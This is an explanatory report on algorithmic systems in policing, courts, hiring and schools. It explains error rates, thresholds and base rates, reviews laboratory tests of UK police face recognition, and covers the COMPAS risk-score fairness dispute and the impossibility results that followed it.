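# Machine learning in policing, hiring and education, and the harms behind calls for documentation

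## What the systems do and how their errors are counted

In machine learning, a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Police forces, courts, employers and schools use such programs, along with simpler statistical formulas, to identify faces, predict where burglaries will happen, sort job applications or set exam grades. A person usually signs the final decision, but the software still strongly influences it because it often determines which names that person looks at first.

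When software helps decide whom the police arrest, whom a company hires or what grade a pupil gets, different people need different information about it, and so different documents. A deployer (the organisation that uses a system on people) needs to know what a score means and how often it is wrong for people like those it is assessing. The developer, which makes the system, holds most of that knowledge and often has commercial reasons to keep some of it private. Someone who loses a job or spends a night in custody because of a score needs enough information to contest it, and a judge or outside researcher needs enough to check everybody else's account. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine learning, warns that a plain one-page summary may suit a consumer but be too thin for an auditor. Datasheets, which describe how a dataset came about, and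 model cards, which state a model's uses, limits and errors by group, are two attempts to record this information.

### What goes in, what comes out, who acts

A face recognition search begins with a photo of someone the police cannot name, often a frame from a security camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for the faces in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The software learns to do this from huge sets of labelled photos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how training adjusts the model to raise the score for two photos of the same person and lower it for photos of different people.

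A facial recognition search returns a list of people who look like the person in the photo. British police search a national database of over 16.5 million facial records, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and an operator checks the list before passing a match to investigators. *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, from the trade body techUK, puts the volume at more than 25,000 searches a month in England and Wales. *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that the FBI's service returned between 2 and 50 candidate photos per search. Someone still has to establish that a person on the list is the person in the photo before the result counts as an identification.

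Predictive policing comes in two forms. Place-based programs take the type, place and time of past crimes from police reports and map small areas where they forecast more crime on the next shift. Commanders then send patrols there. Some of these programs are full machine-learning systems, while others use a formula close to the one seismologists use for aftershocks, in which each burglary temporarily raises the expected number of burglaries nearby. Person-based programs take arrest records and similar files and produce a ranked list of people they rate as likely to shoot someone or be shot. Officers may visit those people, watch them or refer them to social services.

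American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a risk score. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about age, criminal record, current charge and missed court dates to estimate the chance of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. Researchers chose the nine by analysing about 750,000 past cases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, and then set the points for each in a public table. A pending charge counts towards all three scores, while a missed court date more than two years old counts only towards the score for missing another. COMPAS, a commercial rival that predicts reoffending, uses categories such as criminal history, substance use, family and employment, but the R Street Institute (2023) reports that its developer treats the specifics as proprietary.

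The line between "learning" and "plain statistics" is less clear than it sounds. The Public Safety Assessment also uses weights derived from data, but its makers fixed and published them. For a defence lawyer, the useful difference is whether anyone outside the company can recalculate the score.

Employers use software earlier in the process and on far more people. Résumé-ranking tools take the text of an application and the job description and return a score or a ranking. Recruiters read from the top and may never reach the lowest-ranked applicants. Older tools counted keywords, later ones learned from the résumés of people the company had hired, and newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing. Interview-scoring tools compare an applicant's recorded answers, and sometimes the voice or, in some older products, the face, to those of people employers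 rated well.

Schools and exam authorities use the widest mixture of systems. Grade calculation can be ordinary arithmetic. When England cancelled its exams in 2020, the regulator's formula calculated grades from each school's past results, the pupils' earlier attainment and the teachers' rank order, and universities acted on those grades. Other systems look for cheating. Remote proctoring programs use webcam video and screen activity to mark suspicious moments during an exam, while detectors of AI-written text estimate how much of an essay a language model wrote. These detectors are usually trained on samples of both human and AI writing. A teacher or a misconduct panel decides what to do with the result.

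Systems for predicting dropout range from checklists to machine learning. In *Using a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) approach*, England's Department for Education tells schools to combine data on attendance, attainment, behaviour and special needs into a score for each pupil's risk of becoming NEET (not in education, employment or training), and then to add the judgement of staff who know the pupil. In *NEET Risk Index*, Addario, Wilson and colleagues (2026) criticise such checklists for giving each warning sign the same weight. They estimated the weights from national records instead, and found that having been in local authority care nearly tripled a pupil's odds of a long spell out of work and education, while a temporary exclusion in the final year of compulsory school raised them by less than a quarter.

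The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction says its Dropout Early Warning System tried dozens of machine-learning algorithms and kept the one that performed best. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that schools received a list of pupils twice a year, with green, yellow or red beside each name. The department paused the system in October 2023.

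### Counting the mistakes

Almost every dispute about these systems turns on a table with four cells. Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the trait that the system is meant to find. The system flags 300, and 120 of those do have it. (The numbers are invented for ease of arithmetic.)

| | Has the trait | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 620 | 700 |
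| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags (180 out of 800, or 22.5%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom it misses (80 out of 200, or 40%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait (120 out of 300, also 40%). The base rate is the share of all people who have the trait (200 out of 1,000, or 20%), and it does not depend on the software.

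People often confuse the share of innocent people who are wrongly flagged with the share of flagged people who are innocent. In the same table, the first is 22.5% and the second is 60%. A vendor will tend to prefer the first figure, and a defence lawyer the second.

Most systems produce a score first, and somebody then picks a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, a high risk or a pass. Moving the threshold changes every error measure at once:

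| Threshold | Flagged | Of whom have the trait | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 500 | 170 | 41.3% | 15% | 34% |
| As above | 300 | 120 | 22.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Higher | 150 | 80 | 8.8% | 60% | 53% |

Unless the software itself improves, fewer false alarms mean more misses. The right balance depends on what happens to a flagged person. A needless mentoring session does little harm, so a school can set a low threshold, but a needless arrest does serious harm.

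A public dispute over Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, was largely about this setting. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, ran photos of members of Congress against mugshots and got 28 false matches, with people of colour over-represented among them. Amazon answered that the test had used the default threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for police work, and that the make-up of the mugshot collection could have skewed the result. The ACLU replied that a dangerous default with little guidance is itself a fault. That seems right, because a buyer who never reads the documentation gets the default. The percentage sign could also lead a police officer to read "80%" as an 80% chance that the match is correct, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that such confidence figures may not match the true probability.

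The base rate does as much work as the threshold, and it is easier to forget. Keep the error rates of the first table (22.5% and 40%) and apply the system to a group in which only 50 people in 1,000 have the trait. It now flags 30 people correctly and about 214 wrongly, so the positive predictive value falls to 12%. In a group where 400 in 1,000 have the trait, it rises to 64%. In general, with base rate *b*, false positive rate *FPR* and false negative rate *FNR*:

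positive predictive value = *b*(1 − *FNR*) / [*b*(1 − *FNR*) + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*]

The same software can be mostly right about one group and mostly wrong about another, even if it treats every individual the same way. This is why researchers ask for disaggregated evaluation, which reports errors separately for each group, and why the reports also need to include base rates.

Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when software searches a large database for one face. If the threshold for a match lets through one false match per million comparisons, a search of 16.5 million records will return about 16 wrong faces on average. For searches, testers therefore use a different measure, the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people absent from the database that still return a match. This rate is meaningful only if the threshold is above zero. *Face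 Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from NIST, the US standards agency that tests these products, distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold above zero, from "investigation", which uses a threshold of zero. An investigation search returns candidates no matter whom the photo shows, so if the offender is not in the database, every candidate is the wrong person.

Addario and colleagues published a table of correct and incorrect predictions for about 1.09 million English pupils, using their most complete model and a threshold of 50% predicted risk. The model classified 89% of pupils correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would have classified 88% correctly. The model flagged only 25% of the pupils who later spent a year out of work and education, and 2% of those who did not. Of the 52,021 pupils it flagged, 64% went on to spend a year out, compared with 12% of all pupils.

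The model misses 100,934 of the pupils who need help, so it fails as a way to find them all. It does rather well at picking out a smaller group who very probably need help. The researchers advise against a strict cut-off, because a pupil with a 30% risk is well above average but would be left off a list that starts at 50%. They also tested the model on the same pupils whose records were used to set its weights. With a million records, this probably makes the results look only slightly better than they should, but the model could still perform differently on a later year group.

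Wisconsin's designers handled the cut-off more carefully. Their score ran from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, each score also had a margin of error, and a pupil counted as high risk only if the score plus the margin was below 78.5. A pupil who scored 75 was therefore high risk if the margin was 3 but moderate risk if it was 5. The ranking worked, in that *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 70% of high-risk pupils. But this also means that most of the pupils marked in red as high risk graduated on time.

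### The trait and its stand-in

These calculations assume that somebody knows who really has the trait. That is reasonable for face recognition, since two photos either show the same person or they do not. Whether a student graduated is nearly as clear. In most other uses, the system learns from a recorded stand-in for the trait, and testers then grade it against the same stand-in.

Courts care about crime, but their records show arrests. The Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) described one of the assessment's outcomes as "new criminal activity". Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) listed it as "new criminal arrest", which describes the recorded data more accurately.

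Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people on release, and 200 people in each commit a new offence. If the police catch 60% of offenders in the first district and 30% in the second, the records will show 120 arrests in one and 60 in the other. A score trained on those records will rate the first district's residents as twice as risky. The score will also look accurate when checked against later arrests, as long as the policing stays the same. Collecting more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

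Hiring has the same problem and a second one. Employers want good work, but their records show whom they hired and how managers rated them, so software trained on those records also learns the managers' habits. Rejected applicants have no record of work there, so nobody can count the false negatives. (Bail has a similar problem, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date.) Auditors of hiring tools therefore often use the impact ratio instead, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The ratio can reveal disparate impact, which is a disadvantage to a protected group regardless of intent, but it cannot show whether the tool picked the better workers.

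In grading, the aim is to measure what a pupil knows, and the scores of earlier pupils at the same school serve as a proxy. Those scores cannot identify a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results. Errors are perhaps hardest to count for detectors of AI-written text, because outside a laboratory there is often no record of who wrote the essay apart from the student's word.

### Kinds of evidence

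Laboratory tests of face recognition measure errors on photographs of people whose identities the testers know, usually taken in better light than a street camera gets. Re-analyses of court files can compare how often a risk score is wrong for different groups, but only by checking the score against arrests. Simulations of predictive policing show what a program would do over months under stated assumptions, and field trials check whether crime fell when officers followed a program's predictions. In experiments on hiring software, researchers submit résumés that differ in a single detail, such as the name. This isolates the cause of any difference in ranking but does not show how far recruiters follow the ranking. Official records cover everyone a school system or exam authority scored, but researchers can use them only if the authority releases them. Case reports of wrongful arrests prove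 that a failure can happen and often show how, but they do not count the searches that went right. Lawsuits can force the release of documents that no researcher could get, though some settle before a judge rules on the software. Compliance surveys count how many organisations publish what a law requires, but they do not measure whether anybody reads it.

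## Laboratory tests of police face recognition

Laboratory tests of face recognition use photos of people whose identities the testers know. The testers put some of the photos in a database and search it with the rest. Searches for people in the database give the hit rate, the share in which the software returns the right person. Searches for people not in the database give the false positive identification rate. Testers calculate both rates for each group of people.

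All the searches in a test have to run at one threshold, because police systems do. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photo. If the software tends to give two unrelated East Asian women a higher similarity score than two unrelated Polish men, a single threshold will produce more false matches among the women. Most academic studies adjust the threshold for each group until the false positive rates are equal and then compare only the misses. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) criticised this practice in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* because it hides the difference in false matches.

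False match rates also depend on which strangers a test compares. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which strangers of the same age, sex and race produced false matches about 100 times as often as strangers paired at random. A test that compares people of very different ages and sexes can therefore make even a poor product look accurate.

### From guessing gender to matching faces

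*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made error rates by group famous, tested how accurately commercial products classified the person in a single photo as a man or a woman. It did not test face matching. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because existing test collections contained few darker-skinned faces. They labelled each photo by skin type and gender, then used the photos to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The highest error rate for any product was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

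Classifying faces by gender and deciding whether two photos show the same person require different algorithms. Grother and colleagues complained that results like this one had been widely cited against face recognition, although the researchers had not tested any face recognition algorithms. The 34.7% error rate can't be used to estimate how often a police search returns the wrong person, and the products tested are nearly a decade old. The study's design has remained more useful. Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors for combinations of skin type and gender, and found a failure that separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated. The same method later revealed the largest gap between groups in British police software.

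Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They used 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people from US government files of mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Most of the algorithms showed differences. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor below three. When the algorithms compared one photo with another, West African, East African and East Asian faces produced the most false matches and Eastern European faces the fewest. Women's faces produced two to five times as many as men's. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, they reported higher false positive rates for African American women.

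Some algorithms did not show this pattern. Several from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training photos may matter, though the researchers did not test causes. A few developers, including Idemia and NEC, had submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and the algorithms with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate. A police force that bought carefully in 2019 could therefore already have avoided much of the gap.

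The gaps have persisted since then in much of the market. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that they remained in one-to-one matching, even as the leading developers changed places. For searches, NIST now runs good-quality application photos against border photos of about 350,000 people born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. In one example from NIST's guide, the false positive identification rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times that for Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate is more than three times that for Eastern European women.

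Part of such a ratio comes from the database. NIST's holds 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman compares her with more strangers who might resemble her. If false matches fall mostly within a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, this explains a factor of about 3.4, and most of the factor of 200 would come from the software. West African women number only 10,675, so on the same assumption their factor of 19 would be nearer 50 if the groups were the same size.

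### The software behind the British police database

NIST tests prototypes that developers send in, which may not match the software a police force has installed. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of an installed version and published the results on 4 December 2025. The report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covers version 5.5 of the Cognitec software that searches the custody photos in the Police National Database.

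The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photos of 401 volunteers. The adults came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. Each volunteer had a custody-style portrait taken, along with photos from a digital camera and a smartphone like those issued to police. Nearly all also took selfies. The laboratory mixed volunteers' portraits into a database of about 180,000 real custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police, split evenly between Asian, Black and white people and between women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers in the database and 3,914 for volunteers it had left out.

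With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It had much more trouble recognising that somebody was absent:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive identification rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
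| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 10,000 searches for white people who are not in the database would produce about 4 false matches, compared with about 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people. The figure for Black people is an average of about 990 for Black women and 40 for Black men.

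The false match rate for white volunteers is too uncertain to support an exact ratio, so "a hundred times worse" is a loose description. The standard error is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if a single volunteer had caused every false match. The rate was clearly higher for the other volunteers, though, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

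Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes every false match but creates a different inequality. The hit rate drops to 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people (83% for Black men). Missed matches mostly hinder the police, who fail to identify a suspect they have on file, while a false match harms the person wrongly identified.

When the software returns the wrong person, that person is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the search photo, and their custody photo is now on a list of possible suspects. So who ends up on the list depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory estimated the effect by weighting its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. Counting only the six groups tested, Black women make up about 1% of those arrests and White men 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong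 people whom the software ranked first, and White men 29%. When searches were spread evenly across the groups, the share for Black women was 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched can matter more than the bias of the algorithm.

The police have not disclosed which threshold they use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a hit rate above 99% "at the operational setting", which would mean a threshold of about 0.80 or lower on the laboratory's photos. If the threshold is much lower than 0.80, the last two rows of the table are the relevant ones.

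### The replacement

The government had already chosen a new supplier. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same volunteers and essentially the same database. Idemia's software put the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Its highest score for a stranger was 3,051 and its lowest for a true match was 3,981, so any threshold in between gave no errors for any group. These scores are not comparable with Cognitec's, which are on a different scale.

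A perfect score makes it hard to see whether the software treats groups alike, so the laboratory also tried thresholds outside that gap. The fairest comparison sets both products to produce a similar number of false matches overall. These are false matches per 10,000 searches for people who are absent from the database:

| Group | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 | Idemia, threshold 3,500 |
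|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 270 | 200 | 0 |
| White women | 10 | 110 | 0 |
| White men | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| Asian women | 300 | 210 | 0 |
| Asian men | 530 | 280 | 0 |
| Black women | 990 | 380 | 0 |
| Black men | 40 | 80 | 0 |

Idemia's errors are spread far more evenly, though Black women still fare worst. Hit rates also differ between groups at stricter settings. When the threshold is high enough to miss 5% of true matches, the software finds 90% of Black women and 95% of Black men.

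Errors are possible even where the last column shows zero. If all 3,914 searches were independent, a run with no false matches would still be compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 8 in 10,000. The searches involved only 401 volunteers, so the true rate could be higher than that. The laboratory also left out comparisons between two identical twins in the group, whose scores against each other were as high as those of two photos of one person.

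A finding of "no statistically significant difference" needs the same care. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if any difference between groups could plausibly be due to chance, and with only 60 Black women in the test, even quite large differences could be. At a threshold that gave 5% false positives overall, Idemia's false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, and the differences across ethnicity and gender just missed statistical significance. Other British results need similar caution. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, a police summary of earlier work on the NEC software used in London and South Wales, reports no variation between groups in searches made after an event. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences at two of three thresholds. Both findings depend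 on the police keeping to the approved settings. The laboratory's Tony Mansfield told MPs in 2023 that, with live cameras, the NEC software started to show bias against Black people at low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. He did not believe the police were using thresholds that low.

### What police chiefs knew

Police chiefs had known about the Cognitec problem for over a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reported this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The following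 month it reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

That drop is far bigger than the laboratory's figures would suggest, since moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate on the volunteers' photos by only seven percentage points. The documents do not separate right matches from wrong ones, so the other losses have two possible explanations. Many of the lost matches may have been to the wrong people, in which case the forces were complaining about losing bad leads. Or true matches from blurry security footage may score much lower than those from good photos, in which case the stricter threshold removed real suspects. Both are probably true to some extent, and the council could have found out by comparing a sample of the lost matches with the outcomes of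 the cases.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had also not been told earlier. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, saw no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed that more to luck than to design. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. The number of people officers had questioned after a false match is unknown.

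The Home Office replied that it had acted on the findings. It had bought and tested a new algorithm, with operational trials due in early 2026, and had asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The police had reissued training and guidance. Its main defence was that the software makes no decisions, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every possible match, and the police treat the result as intelligence that needs other evidence. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office added that it would use the laboratory's evidence to choose the new threshold and would monitor the results, but that the police could later change the threshold.

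This reply explains what happens after a false match, but not the reversal of 2024 or the age of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that the police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. This is the vendor's own claim, but it fits the wider record. Grother's slides show large and lasting gains in accuracy across the industry and list the use of old algorithms as a risk.

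### Outside the laboratory

The volunteers' photos were much better than most of those police work with. All the types of photo showed the whole face in focus with the eyes open, and in all but the selfies the person faced the camera. Photographers retook blurred shots. Police searches often start with images from security, doorbell or dashboard cameras. The laboratory warned that scores shift with image quality and that police may need different thresholds for different uses. If a poor photo lowers the score of a true match from 3,981 to 2,500, an Idemia user must either miss the suspect or lower the threshold into the range where the differences between groups reappear.

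Bad photos also affect groups unequally. In the 2019 tests, Black people had the lowest miss rates on standardised mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates than others on hurried border photos. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists poor lighting of dark skin as one cause of such misses. False matches are a separate problem, because they occur between people who look alike even when the photos are excellent. Grother and colleagues used no surveillance footage, so their very large study cannot give error rates for it.

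The real database is also about 100 times larger than the laboratory's, with some 19 million custody photos compared with 180,000, and a larger database usually produces more false matches. Some software is an exception. In 2019, Idemia's false positive rate barely changed with database size. No such result is on record for the Cognitec version that the police used, so its false positive rates may be higher in real searches than in the laboratory at the same threshold.

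The largest omission from these tests is the officer who reviews the software's results. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software alone and excluded the operators' judgement, yet the Home Office's defence rests on that judgement. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at matching unfamiliar faces and that their skill varies widely. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the software is often better than people at this task and makes its mistakes on hard cases, which human reviewers may be unable to correct. A wrong candidate is at the top of the list because, out of millions of faces, theirs looks most like the suspect's. To measure how well officers reject such candidates, testers would need to give them lists from real searches, some without the right person, and count how often they pick somebody anyway.

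## Statistical studies of risk scores used in criminal courts

Nobody knows at a bail hearing whether the defendant will commit another crime, so researchers who study risk scores have to compare old scores with what happened afterwards. The best-known study of this kind examined COMPAS, a commercial score from Northpointe (now called equivant), and started an argument about what makes a score fair. Within a year, researchers had proved that no score can pass both sides' tests of fairness except in special cases.

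### ProPublica's study of Broward County

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to hold until trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

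COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated medium and high together as higher risk. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The main tables cover 7,214 people, of whom these are the Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
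|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When ProPublica raised the threshold to a score of 8, the false positive rates became 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

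The COMPAS score was not very accurate for anybody. ProPublica reported that it was right 61% of the time, but that figure is the positive predictive value, the share of all flagged defendants who reoffended. Counting the correct low scores as well gives 65%. A separate COMPAS score for violent crime did worse. Only one in five of the people it flagged were arrested again for a violent crime, compared with about one in nine of everyone scored.

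### The vendor's reply

Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias, as equivant's *Response to ProPublica* records. Its argument relied on the last row of the table. Among people with a higher-risk label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge could draw roughly the same conclusion from the label for either group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this property predictive parity. A related test, calibration, checks whether people with the same score have the same chance of a new arrest whatever their group. Other researchers found that COMPAS passed this test for race.

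Neither side disputed the counts, and ProPublica had published both sets of percentages itself. They disagreed over which group to start from. ProPublica took the people who had no new arrest and calculated what share had a bad score, which is what an innocent defendant would ask. Northpointe took the people with a bad score and calculated what share had a new arrest, which is closer to what a judge needs to know.

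A high-risk label did not mean the same risk for men and women in Broward County, which was a problem by Northpointe's standard. ProPublica found that 47.5% of high-risk women had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

### Why the two tests conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from the gap in base rates. The derivation uses only the four cells of the table. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* people have a new arrest. The score misses a share *FNR* of them and correctly flags the other *pN*(1 − *FNR*). Of the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest, it wrongly flags a share *FPR*, or (1 − *p*)*N* × *FPR* people.

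If *PPV* is the positive predictive value, the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags is (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*. Putting in the two counts and cancelling *N* gives:

(1 − *p*) × *FPR* = *p*(1 − *FNR*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's identity:

*FPR* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*)

With the Broward County figures, the three factors are:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
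- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The formula necessarily reproduces ProPublica's false positive rates because it only rearranges the same counts, but it can show what would happen if something changed. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for both groups, the last two factors would be equal across groups, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be 1.63 times that for white defendants (1.059 divided by 0.649). The actual ratio was 1.91. Most of the disparity that ProPublica found therefore comes from the difference in base rates, and the rest comes mainly from COMPAS flagging 72% of Black defendants who had a new arrest but only 52% of white ones.

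Chouldechova calculated that if a developer equalised the false positive rates while keeping "higher risk" at the same probability of a new arrest for both groups, the score would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. The developer could instead equalise the rates by setting a different threshold for each group, so that "higher risk" means a somewhat different probability for Black and white defendants. She thought this might be better, at least in some cases, because even a small difference in meaning allows a much wider range of error rates.

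To show how the gap in false positive rates could affect sentences, Chouldechova considered a hypothetical court that gives the minimum sentence to everyone with a low score and the maximum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups would then differ by the length of the sentencing range times the difference in false positive rates. For a range of 0 to 12 months, the Broward County rates would mean about 2.6 extra months on average for Black defendants who do not reoffend. No court is known to sentence so mechanically.

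Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, with no threshold. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated, so that in each group 30% of the people who score 0.3 have a new arrest. The average score of people who will have a new arrest must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who will not.

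The reason these clash is short. If the scores in a group are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in it who will have a new arrest. Let *x* be the average score of those who will not have one and *y* the average score of those who will. Per person, the sum is then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to:

*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. All three conditions can then hold only if the base rate *p* is also the same in both groups, or if the score predicts perfectly, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can nearly hold only when one of these two cases nearly holds. Their result covers any method of assigning scores, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

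The proofs do not show whether the recorded base rates are accurate. Chouldechova noted that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. As with any score trained on arrests, part of the difference in *p* between groups may reflect differences in policing.

### An error in the data, and a formula nobody could check

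ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years after its release, Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS score in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and was the first to point out a serious mistake in the data. The arrest records stopped around 1 April 2016, so a two-year study should have excluded anyone scored after 1 April 2014. ProPublica excluded these people only if they had no new arrest, which wrongly left 998 people in the data.

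Removing them lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate does not change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changes. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The positive predictive value, which Northpointe relied on, falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so about half of the people with a higher-risk label had no new arrest within two years. Northpointe had used the same files for its reply and also missed the error. Chouldechova's inputs came from these files too, but the corrected counts make her point slightly stronger, since the base rates alone now imply a ratio of 1.73 instead of 1.63.

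Outsiders could correct ProPublica's mistake because ProPublica had published its files. But ProPublica reported that Northpointe had shared only the basics of its COMPAS formula, including that the score took account of education and employment, and not the calculations. The reporters said the score was based on 137 questions. In January 2018 Dressel and Farid argued in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that a model with only two variables, age and the number of earlier convictions, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS.

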